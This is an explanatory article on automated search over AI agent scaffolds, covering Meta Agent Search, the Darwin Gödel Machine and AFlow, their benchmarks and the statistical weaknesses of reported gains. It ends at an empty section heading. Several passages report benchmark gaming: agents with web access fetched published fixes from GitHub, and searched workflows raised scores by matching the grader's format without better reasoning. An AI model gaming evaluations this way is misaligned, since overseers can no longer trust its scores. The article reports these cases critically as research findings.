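# Automated design of AI agent scaffolds with an archive of earlier versions

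## What an agent scaffold is and what a search over scaffolds needs

Automated scaffold design is a line of AI research in which language models write and revise the software that turns language models into agents. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. To fix a bug or query a database, it needs surrounding code that presents the task, runs the commands the model produces, returns the results and eventually ends the work. This code is the agent's scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many engineers and recent papers call it a "harness", and Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how blurred the vocabulary has become.

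Developers can improve an agent by training the model further or by changing the scaffold. Ren and colleagues describe training as slower and more lasting, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. Most of the searches that researchers have built since 2024 freeze the model's weights and rewrite only the scaffold, which is the code around the model. Two of the main searches are Meta Agent Search, in which a model writes new agents from a list of earlier ones, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Both store earlier variants in an archive and build later ones from it.

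### A coding agent with two tools

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that is little more than a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools and a prompt. The shell tool runs terminal commands, and the edit tool displays, creates or overwrites files. The prompt gives the location of a code repository, the problem to solve and how to run the repository's tests.

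One problem in the test set concerns Django, a Python framework for websites. Its login function queries the database even when the caller supplies no username. The scaffold sends the model a description of this problem and of the two tools. The model returns a request, perhaps to search the repository for the word "authenticate". It cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Later requests might be to view a file, then edit it, then run some tests. The loop continues until the model returns a reply with no tool request.

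The accepted Django fix adds two lines that return immediately if the username or password is missing. But the edit tool can only overwrite whole files, so unless the model works through the shell, it has to reproduce the entire file to insert them, and an error anywhere in the copy can break other code. With a tool that replaces one string with another, the model only has to write the relevant lines. This makes the edit easier without changing the model's training on Django.

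Zhang and colleagues' search found this improvement to the edit tool. It also found that the agent did better when it made several attempts and another model call picked the best one. With these and other changes to the scaffold, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% using the same model throughout.

A paired experiment shows more precisely how such gains arise. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 coding tasks under two configurations, with room for only 20,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation. The control configuration kept the full conversation and stopped the run when it no longer fitted. The other configuration shortened old tool output and sent a reminder when the model kept repeating a failing command. It solved 72 tasks, while the control solved 43. With room for 262,144 tokens, the two solved similar numbers of tasks, so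 most of the scaffold's advantage had come from making up for the shortage of room.

It is less clear how much the choice between mature scaffolds matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. Such comparisons rarely include a control for chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added one by rerunning the same scaffold unchanged. They tested seven models in three production scaffolds on 45 hard tasks. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed a median of 13%. Some pairings of model and scaffold were real exceptions. With one model, the scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit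 the output limit. With another model, it led one of them by 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, attributes 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task.

These findings are compatible. A crude scaffold, or one that handles a tight constraint badly, can lower a model's score by many points, while the differences between competent scaffolds are smaller and depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a bare scaffold, which left more room for their 30-point gain than a competent one would have.

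### The three parts of a search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) sets out a three-part formulation that most later work shares. The search space is the set of scaffolds the system can represent, the search algorithm determines how the system explores that space, and the evaluation function scores each candidate.

The narrowest common search space consists of prompts. PromptBreeder, an earlier system that Hu and colleagues discuss, mutates only the wording of an agent's instructions. Suppose a good design would ask the model for two answers, compare them, and ask for a third only if they disagree. A prompt can tell the model to check its work within one call, but it can't add another call. A space of graphs, in which nodes are model calls and connections carry the output of one call to the next, can represent three calls and a vote. But the third call can be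 conditional only if the designer of the graph notation included a type of connection for that.

A scaffold written in code can express a condition as an ordinary "if" statement. Python, like most programming languages, is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation that any program can carry out, given enough time and memory. Since a scaffold is a program, every possible scaffold can be written in Python, including scaffolds with tools and control flow that nobody has thought of. Hu and colleagues add that, in practice, code also helps because people can read it and a search can build on existing software libraries.

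Even if the space contains a good design, finding it is hard, because the space is unbounded and random edits to a program mostly produce programs that crash. Language models help because they were trained on large amounts of human code and tend to propose changes that a programmer might plausibly make. They can also read the log of a failed attempt before proposing a change. Ren and colleagues contrast this with older self-improving systems, which had to search through something close to assembly code or through raw network weights. Models help less with a custom graph notation because little of it appears in their training data. Even in code, their proposals often fail. In the coding experiment of Zhang and colleagues, only 51.3% of the generated agents could still perform basic edits to a codebase.

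The search algorithm has to divide its effort between refining designs that already score well and trying unfamiliar ones. The archive of earlier versions is part of this algorithm.

The evaluation function usually measures the share of test tasks that a candidate solves, though it could also cover cost, speed or safety. Properties it doesn't measure don't directly influence selection. For example, if two variants each solve 30 tasks but one leaves private files readable by everyone, a function that counts only solved tasks scores them equally.

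The score is also noisy, and measuring it precisely is expensive. Evaluating one agent on 60 coding tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350, which rules out long tests for every variant. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a true difference of about 12 points only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. If a new variant scores slightly higher than its parent, the difference may therefore be luck.

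### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on self-modifying coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The Django problem belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task starts from a real issue that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that everything else still works. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass.

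OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Often the tests rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django repair after a short hint.

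When the model is frozen during a search, memorised answers help parent and child scaffolds alike, so they probably distort absolute scores more than comparisons between variants. They could still distort the comparisons, because a new scaffold might score higher merely by making answers easier to recall or look up. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 93% to 95% of the 391 tasks that it completed in all three of their scaffolds, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

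Polyglot comes from Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider, and includes tasks in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. In a typical task, the agent receives an instruction and a repository, reads the surrounding files to work out what the program must do, and writes the solution mostly from scratch in a single file. SWE-bench tasks more often require finding the right place in a large existing codebase and may involve changing several files. On the public Polyglot leaderboard, an agent may see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues counted only the first attempt and never showed the agent the results, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

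### Proof or trial

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known theoretical design for a self-improving machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This is a far stricter requirement than a benchmark score, which is weak grounds for rewriting a system. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life: $u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$, where $t$ is the present and $T$ the end of its life. A built-in searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and carries out a rewrite when it has proved that switching now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Since leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, such a switch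 is optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources. But the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether because of Gödel's limits on formal systems or because it lacks time. This is an immediate problem for agents built on language models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, whether an extra testing tool helps depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and nobody knows how to derive that from axioms. Their system still rewrites itself, but uses a benchmark run instead of a proof.

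A search that judges changes by measured scores instead of proofs can get stuck at a design where every small change looks worse, even though a much better design exists elsewhere. Schmidhuber's theorem had ruled out this problem for searches that rely on proof.

### Stepping stones and the archive

The clearest demonstrations come from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve by mutation and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. If the networks are scored by how close the robot finishes to the goal, a robot that drives into a dead end just short of the goal scores well. A robot that has learned the first part of the long way round may finish further from the goal than it started, so selection discards it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive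 Evolution* (2012) describes how the population often converges on a dead end from which it cannot reach the goal. In the hardest maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selection by distance to the goal failed in all 100 runs.

Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. They use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate forms that lead to a solution but don't necessarily score well themselves. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart and must first be loosened by pushing them together.

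Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. The algorithm keeps a record of earlier behaviours, called the archive. For a new individual $x$ it computes the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours among the archive and the current population, $\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. In a maze the distance can be how far apart two robots finish. Individuals with a high $\rho$ reproduce, and those above a fixed threshold enter the archive permanently. Once the archive contains robots stuck in every dead end, a new robot must finish somewhere else to get a high $\rho$. In the maze where selection by distance to the goal had failed, novelty search found the goal in 48 of 100 runs.

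Quality-diversity algorithms, to which Mouret and Clune contributed in 2015, look for many solutions that behave differently from one another and also perform well. Zhang and colleagues' system takes something from the archive, modifies it, and keeps the result if it is interestingly new. They draw this pattern from the quality-diversity tradition and from a 2015 book by Stanley and Lehman.

An archive of scaffolds is used somewhat differently from the archive in novelty search. It stores each variant's code and benchmark score, mainly to supply material for new variants, and the score still guides the search. Novelty search can compare two robots by the distance between their final positions, but scaffolds have no obvious equivalent. Hu and colleagues let the language model that writes the agents judge what is interestingly new.

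Scaffold design may not be deceptive in the way the mazes are, since their designers put the dead ends there on purpose. Hu and colleagues report one case that suggests it is. The best agent from their search on a set of visual puzzles relied on an elaborate feedback mechanism, which they traced to three ideas from separate earlier agents. None of the three had brought high performance when it first appeared. A search that kept only its top scorer could have lost them, though one successful run cannot show that such a search would have failed to find another way.

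## Meta Agent Search: writing new agents from a list of earlier ones

This feedback mechanism came from a search that Hu and colleagues call Meta Agent Search. They published it in 2024 to show that a language model can design agents by writing them in code, and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. The paper's title, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, has since become a name for the field, and Madžar and Mekterović (2026) use it for their survey of the literature from 2022 to 2026.

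The search uses two frozen models. GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, runs the meta agent and writes the new agents. The cheaper GPT-3.5 runs inside those agents and answers the questions. Newer models have long overtaken both, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the algorithm is still a good place to start because it has few parts.

### How one iteration works

The archive starts with agents that people designed. For the puzzle experiment, Hu and colleagues put in five techniques from the research literature, each as a short program:

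- Chain-of-Thought asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.
- Self-Consistency samples five such answers and combines them by a vote or a further model call.
- Self-Refine adds a critic and lets the model revise its answer up to five times.
- LLM Debate gives several copies of the model different roles and has them argue for two rounds.
- Quality-Diversity asks repeatedly for answers that differ from the earlier ones, then combines them.

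For other benchmarks, they added two more. Step-back Abstraction first has the model identify the principles involved in the problem, and Role Assignment uses one model call to choose an expert role and the next to answer in that role.

At each iteration the meta agent receives one long prompt containing a description of the benchmark with a sample question, the code of a small framework, instructions for the reply, a list of common programming mistakes, and the whole archive with every agent's score. The prompt describes the meta agent as an expert machine learning researcher. It includes instructions to maximise the score "by proposing interestingly new agents", look for lessons and stepping stones in the archive, and take inspiration from academic papers, including those from other fields. The final instruction, in capitals, is to think outside the box.

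The reply contains the reasoning behind the design, a name for it, and the code of a Python function called "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer. The meta agent decides everything in between, including how many model calls the function makes, what each call receives, and what happens to the outputs.

The framework takes fewer than 100 lines of code and handles routine work such as sending a prompt to GPT-3.5 and reading the reply. To set up a model call, the meta agent specifies a role, such as "Physics Expert", the fields that the reply must contain, such as "thinking" and "answer", and a temperature, which controls how much the replies vary. The framework then builds the prompt from the information the agent passes on. It labels each piece with its origin, so that a later call can distinguish a critic's comments from its own earlier reasoning. Self-Refine takes about 30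 lines in this framework. One call answers, a second criticises the answer, and a loop passes the criticism back until the critic accepts the answer or five rounds have passed.

Before testing a new agent, the meta agent reviews its own proposal twice. In the first round, it compares the proposal with the archive, including the code, and decides whether the design is innovative. If not, it proposes another. It also looks for bugs and possible improvements. The prompt for the second round only asks for another revision of the code, using the list of common mistakes, although the paper describes both rounds as a check on novelty. The model therefore judges the novelty of its own proposal only once.

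The new agent then answers a set of validation questions, which are used only to score candidates during the search. If its code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries up to five times to fix the code. The search then adds the agent and its score to the archive, so the prompt for the next iteration is slightly longer.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) formalize this kind of loop in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. In slightly simplified form, iteration $t$ samples a new agent $f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid A_{t-1})$ and adds it to the archive $A_{t-1}$ with its score $s_t$, giving $A_t = A_{t-1} \cup \{(f_t, s_t)\}$. $\Pi$ is the meta agent, or more exactly the probability distribution over the programs its model might write after reading the archive.

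$\Pi$ has no index $t$ because the meta agent's model, instructions and procedure stay the same throughout a search. Any improvement during the search must therefore come from the archive in the meta agent's prompt or from luck. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so a search could in principle improve it too, but they leave this to future work.

The algorithm also has no rule for choosing a parent. Every agent, weak or strong, stays in the archive and goes into the prompt at each iteration. The model chooses whether to refine the current leader or try something unfamiliar. This works because the archives are small, with at most 37 agents after 30 iterations from seven starting designs. Even so, El and colleagues found that the cost of designing the next agent rose linearly as the prompt grew.

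The meta agent sees each earlier agent's code and overall score, but not which questions the agent got wrong or what it wrote before answering them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this discards much of the information from the evaluations, and suggest letting the meta agent read the logs.

### The puzzle experiment

Hu and colleagues' most detailed case uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every cell next to a grey cell turns blue.

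The agents received the grids as arrays of numbers and had to write a program that carried out the rule. For this experiment the framework had two extra functions. One ran a candidate program on the example pairs and reported which it got right, and the other applied the program to the new grid. An answer counted only if every cell was correct.

ARC was hard for the models of the time, so Hu and colleagues used only puzzles from the easier public set with grids no larger than five by five. They used 20 for validation and held out 60 for testing. Every agent attempted each puzzle five times, and the search ran for 25 iterations.

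The best agent produced by Meta Agent Search succeeded in 41 of 300 test attempts, or 13.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 3.9 points. The hand-designed agents ranged from 4.0% (± 2.2) for LLM Debate to 8.0% (± 3.2), or 24 of 300 attempts, for Self-Consistency.

The rise from 8% to nearly 14% is weaker evidence than it looks. The two intervals overlap. If we treat all 300 attempts as independent, the 5.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. But five attempts at the same puzzle are not independent, so there is more uncertainty about how the agents would do on other puzzles. Hu and colleagues also tested every new agent on the 60 test puzzles and picked the top three by those same scores. If 25 agents were equally good and their scores varied as much as the intervals imply, the highest scorer would land about 4 points above the average by chance.

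Even so, some of the gain is probably real. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the top three agents, those agents solved between 30.0% and 37.0% of tasks, while no hand-designed agent solved more than 23.0%. The GPT-4o scores were not used to pick the three agents. Results with two Claude models were more mixed.

The agents also differed greatly in how many model calls they made. The best agent's code makes up to 41 per attempt, compared with five or six for Self-Consistency. Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a simple agent that made the same number of calls, so they could not separate the effect of the design from the effect of the extra calls.

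### How the best design came together

The annotated score curve in the conference version shows how the search progressed. An early agent planned a general strategy before writing any detailed code. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that used step-by-step reasoning to generate several answers, refined them, and combined the best. Most later designs reused this pattern. Scores rose further with an agent whose memory supported more rounds of refinement, and then with a larger version of the same idea. The best agent added several critics.

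The three ideas behind those critics came from earlier iterations. The meta agent introduced the collection of diverse feedback in iteration 5, experts who judge a particular trait of the program (such as efficiency or simplicity) in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. The final design combines all three, which Hu and colleagues compare to crossover in biological evolution, where offspring inherit traits from more than one parent. The full archive makes such combinations easy because the prompt contains the code of every earlier agent. A search that edits one parent at a time would normally need several steps to combine the same ideas.

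The published code of this agent, which the meta agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", works as follows:

1. Five model calls each write a candidate program. The agent runs them on the example pairs and drops any that fails on all of them.
2. For each remaining program, one call writes "human-like" feedback, and three more comment as an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert.
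3. The agent merges this feedback with the results on the example pairs and asks for a revised program. It does this three times, and adopts each revision that gets at least one example right.
4. It ranks the programs by the number of examples solved and shows the top three to a final call, which writes the program that produces the answer.

It is not obvious why the experts should help. A reviewer of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re points out that ARC checks only whether the output grid is correct, so a program gains nothing from being efficient or readable. The reviewer thinks the simplicity expert might help, because a simpler program may be less likely to depend on accidental features of the examples. Finding out would require removing the experts one at a time and measuring the score again, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

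The code gives another reason for doubt. The agent merges the feedback by splitting it into words, putting them in a Python set, and joining them again, which removes duplicates and does not preserve order. Advice such as "check the border before filling the row" might therefore reach the model as "row before the check filling border", mixed with words from all the other feedback. According to a comment in the code, this step is meant to avoid redundancy. GPT-3.5 may still have learned something from the scrambled words, but it never received a complete sentence from the critics. The third step is also flawed, because a revision that solves one example can replace a program that solved two.

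Hu and colleagues inspected the generated code by hand for harmful behaviour. These two flaws are harmless, but they are mistakes in the search's best agent that can't be detected from its score alone. The agent may owe its success mainly to its many attempts and to the check against the example pairs. If so, the history of iterations 5, 11 and 12 shows that ideas passed from earlier agents to later ones, but not that they raised the score.

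### Four question-answering benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of four other benchmarks. DROP has reading questions that require counting, sorting or comparing information in a passage. MGSM has grade-school math word problems in several languages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The searches on the first three each used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions. The GPQA search used only 32 validation questions and 166 test questions, and each agent answered every question five times.

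The comparison also includes OPRO, which optimises only the wording of a prompt. The table gives the test scores with 95% confidence intervals. The reading scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty starting archive |
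|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 65.8 ± 0.9 (Role Assignment) | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
| Multi-task | 65.9 ± 3.2 (Self-Consistency) | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| Science | 31.6 ± 3.2 (Self-Refine) | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

Meta Agent Search beat the best hand-designed agent by 13.6 points in reading and 14.4 in mathematics, far more than the uncertainty from the test questions. In the other two domains it leads by 3.7 and 3.0 points, less than the uncertainty of about 4.5 points in the difference between two such scores. The paper reports that the search found superior agents in every domain, but its intervals support this only for reading and mathematics. They also support a lead over prompt optimisation only in those two domains, where the search is ahead by 10.3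 and 22.8 points, compared with 2 points or less elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of error. In reading and mathematics, GPT-3.5 mostly had the information it needed, and its errors were slips in calculation or invented details, which a second look can catch. Many of the multi-task and science questions require factual knowledge. One sample question asks which constellation forms a bright W in the northern sky. If the model can't supply the answer, Cassiopeia, combining several copies of it is unlikely to help, and the agents had no search engine. The explanation fits the results, but Hu and colleagues did not test it, for example by sorting the wrong answers by type.

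In a published science agent called "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent", a physicist, a chemist, a biologist and a generalist each answer the question. Three critics review each answer, all four experts revise their answers, and a last call decides, which makes 21 calls in all. The meta agent's names and comments don't reliably describe what its programs do, as was also the case with the structured feedback on ARC. The "Divide and Conquer Agent" breaks a question into sub-problems for "specialised experts", but the code assigns them in a fixed rotation, so the first always goes to the physics expert, even if it is about cell biology. The "Verified Multimodal Agent", from the mathematics search, prompts for a "visual representation" of the problem and uses another call to verify it, although the framework passes only text between calls.

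These agents are all workflows, in which code fixes the sequence of calls. They answer self-contained questions rather than using a computer over many steps as a coding agent does. Although the search space in principle contained every possible program, the designs are mostly new arrangements of familiar parts: roles, criticism, revision and voting. This is to be expected, since the archive began with such parts and the prompt referred the model to the research literature. According to the emptysqua.re review, the meta agent had reinvented peer review and committees, which people developed for their own teams.

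Hu and colleagues also tested the best mathematics agents on other benchmarks. These agents beat the hand-designed ones by a wide margin on two more sets of word problems, but by less or not at all outside mathematics.

### Starting from an empty archive

Hu and colleagues repeated the search on the four benchmarks without the human-designed starting agents to see how much those examples had helped. The archive still grew with each iteration, so this experiment measures the value of the examples but not that of the archive. Even without these examples, the meta agent had the same framework and instructions, and GPT-4o had presumably learned techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism from its training data.

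Without the starting designs, the search still outscored every hand-designed agent, but the margins exceeded the noise only in reading and mathematics. Compared with the search that began with those designs, its score was 5.5 points lower in reading and 14.1 points higher in mathematics (67.5% against 53.4%). The multi-task and science scores changed by less than their uncertainty.

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that the familiar designs had narrowed the search, and that math problems benefit from a wider range of approaches. If so, filling an archive with good examples can hold a search back, because the model keeps producing variations on them. But the difference may also be luck. The paper gives only one result for each setting, and its confidence intervals measure only how much a given agent's score varies by chance during testing. A second search run the same way might find a much better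 or worse agent.

Later experiments by El and colleagues suggest that this kind of chance matters considerably. They ran the search three times per benchmark, again with GPT-4o writing agents for GPT-3.5, and chose the final agent by its score on the questions used during the search. On separate test questions, the chosen agents averaged 71.9 in reading, against 64.8 for the best starting design. They averaged 41.2% against 38.4% in mathematics, 66.2% against 62.8% in multi-task questions, and 29.7% against 30.0% in science. The reading gain was about half as large as in the original paper, and most of the mathematics gain disappeared. El and colleagues used smaller test sets, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But similar searches have produced mathematics scores of 41%, 53% and 67%, so it is hard to attribute the 14-point gap to the empty archive. El and colleagues also found that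 the meta agent did better when it ignored its own earlier designs.

Repeating a search was affordable by the field's standards, though not trivial. Hu and colleagues put the cost of one search and its evaluations at about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other benchmarks. Most of this went to GPT-3.5 calls for testing new agents, and little to GPT-4o, which designed them. On ARC, testing 25 new agents five times on each of 80 puzzles took 10,000 attempts, many with dozens of calls. Zhang and colleagues later spent about as much as one of these searches on evaluating a single coding agent on 60 tasks.

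## AFlow: searching a tree of workflows

Meta Agent Search puts every earlier design into one prompt, which grows with each round. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFLOW*, arrange the designs in a tree instead. In each round, their system AFlow picks one earlier workflow, and a language model changes it after reading only that workflow's code and history. (This group is not the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose first author is also called Zhang.)

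### Nodes, edges and operators

A node in AFlow is one call to a language model, defined by the model, the prompt, the temperature and the output format, such as JSON or plain text. The edges determine the order of the calls and what each one receives. They are Python code, as in Meta Agent Search, so they can include loops and conditions.

The search can change the prompts and the code. To keep the search space manageable, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues fix the model, the temperature and the output format, so the search can't find, for example, that a cheaper model would be good enough for one of the steps.

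They also supply operators, which are ready-made components for common steps:

- Generate produces an answer or a program, and Format puts it into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer and then rewrites it.
- Ensemble shows the model several candidate answers, labelled with letters, and returns the one it picks.
- Test runs a program on test cases and asks the model to repair it if it fails, for up to three rounds.
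- Programmer has the model write Python code for a problem, runs the code and returns the output.
- Custom is a single model call with a prompt that the search writes itself.

The search selects which operators to use and where, but it is allowed to write prompts only for Custom. The other operators have built-in prompts that it must not change.

### One round of the search

AFlow splits the data at random, with 20% for validation during the search and 80% for the final test. It starts from a blank template, a single model call without a prompt of its own, and runs it five times on the validation questions. It then keeps only the questions on which the template's score varies a lot. This saves money, because a question that every workflow gets right can't separate good workflows from bad ones. But the filter also drops questions that the template always gets wrong, some of which a better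 workflow might have solved.

In at least one search, the filter seems to have removed few validation questions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues published the log of a search on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems from which they took 617 of the hardest. The scores in the log are all multiples of 1/595, as five runs on 119 questions would produce. The validation set was a fifth of the 617 problems, or about 123, so the filter must have kept almost all of them.

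AFlow searches with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. A Go program builds a tree of possible moves, extends a promising branch, estimates how good the new position is, and uses the result to update its estimates for every earlier position on that branch. In AFlow, each node in the tree is a complete workflow.

A round begins with selection. AFlow draws a parent at random from a short list containing the three best workflows so far and the blank template. If the list has $n$ workflows with scores $s_i$, the chance of drawing workflow $i$ is

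$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

The term $\lambda/n$ gives every workflow the same minimum chance of being selected, and the fraction favours workflows with high scores. The main text sets $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$.

Suppose three candidates have scores of 60, 55 and 50. The exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.018, and the chances of being selected are about 76%, 16% and 8%. If the same scores are written as fractions (0.60, 0.55 and 0.50), the exponentials are 1, 0.98 and 0.96, and the chances are about 34%, 33% and 33%. Whether AFlow strongly favors the top candidate or picks almost at random therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

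Zhang, Xiang and colleagues do not specify the scale of the scores. Their log records scores as fractions, but an $\alpha$ of 0.4 makes sense only for percentage points. Their appendix also swaps the two settings, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which would give selection probabilities of 53%, 28% and 19% if scores are in percentage points. In the log, the best MATH workflow appeared in round 5, and the search built on it at most three times in the remaining 15 rounds. With percentage points and the main text's settings, the expected number is roughly six or seven. The search probably favored the best workflow less strongly than this, but one log is not enough to tell whether the scale or the settings explain the difference.

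In the expansion step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the parent's code and prompts, the changes tried on this parent in earlier rounds, and how each one affected the score. It also receives examples of the workflow's answers next to the expected ones, which Meta Agent Search does not give its model. It may make one modification, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.

AFlow then runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and averages the scores. This reduces run-to-run noise, but not the uncertainty from having only 119 questions. The best MATH workflow scored 2.4 points higher than its parent, a difference of about three questions.

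In the last step, AFlow records the change and whether it raised the score in a note added only to the parent. A game program would update the whole branch. The new workflow's own score goes into a global ranking, from which AFlow makes its next selection, so the tree mainly organises the record of past changes. The process stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows have not improved for five rounds.

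### Results on six benchmarks

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared AFlow with hand-designed methods and with Meta Agent Search, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, HumanEval and MBPP involve writing short Python functions, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. DROP is the reading benchmark that Hu and colleagues also used. Results for HotpotQA and DROP are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages of problems solved, all averaged over three test runs.

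| Benchmark | One direct call | Best hand-designed method | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 (Self-Consistency) | 67.2 | 80.3 |

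AFlow's average score is 4.3 points higher than the best hand-designed method's and 13.1 points higher than Meta Agent Search's. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 5.7% over manual designs and 19.5% over earlier automated methods.

The largest gains over hand-designed methods are on MBPP and MATH, where AFlow's workflows can run code and the hand-designed methods can't. The best MBPP workflow writes three programs, picks one with Ensemble, runs Test, and makes another call if the test fails. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Test uses the first of each problem's test cases. The best MATH workflow combines the Programmer operator with several written solutions. A hand-designed method with the same tools might have closed much of the gap.

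Some of the improvement also comes from matching the grader's format. In the MATH search, the model began asking for the final answer in the notation the grader expects, although nobody had told it the scoring rules. The best HotpotQA workflow ends with a call that shortens the answer to a bare name or phrase. This raises the score without improving the reasoning, because F1 penalises surplus words.

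In an ablation on GSM8K, AFlow scored 93.5% with the operators and 93.1% without them, which suggests that they may not matter much. Without the operators, the search produced its own version of Ensemble, which solves a problem by algebra, by a visual approach and by estimation, and then compares the answers. But a single direct call already solves 92.7% of GSM8K, so the benchmark leaves little room for operators to raise the score. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on MBPP or MATH.

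AFlow also argues that good workflows let small models replace large ones. According to the abstract, smaller models outperform GPT-4o on specific tasks at 4.55% of its cost, but the detailed figures, which are for HumanEval, show a tie at that cost. GPT-4o, called once per problem, solved 93.9% for $0.64, and DeepSeek-V2.5 matched it with an AFlow workflow for $0.03. Other workflows reached 94.7% at 5.92% and 8.05% of GPT-4o's cost, a lead of about one problem in a test set of 131. These costs include the test run but not the search. A workflow also has to suit the model that runs it. The one found with DeepSeek scored only 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini.

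For tasks without a right answer, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluation function, scoring outputs out of 20. One task was to write a novel, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own declined to produce "exactly 20,000 words". After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that drafts an outline and character profiles before writing the chapters. This workflow produced 27,000 words and received full marks from GPT-4o and an average of 19.3 from three human annotators. On a second task, involving research proposals, GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on which workflow was worst, but GPT-4o gave it 17.6 and the annotators gave it 9.7.

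### Is a tree a better memory than a list?

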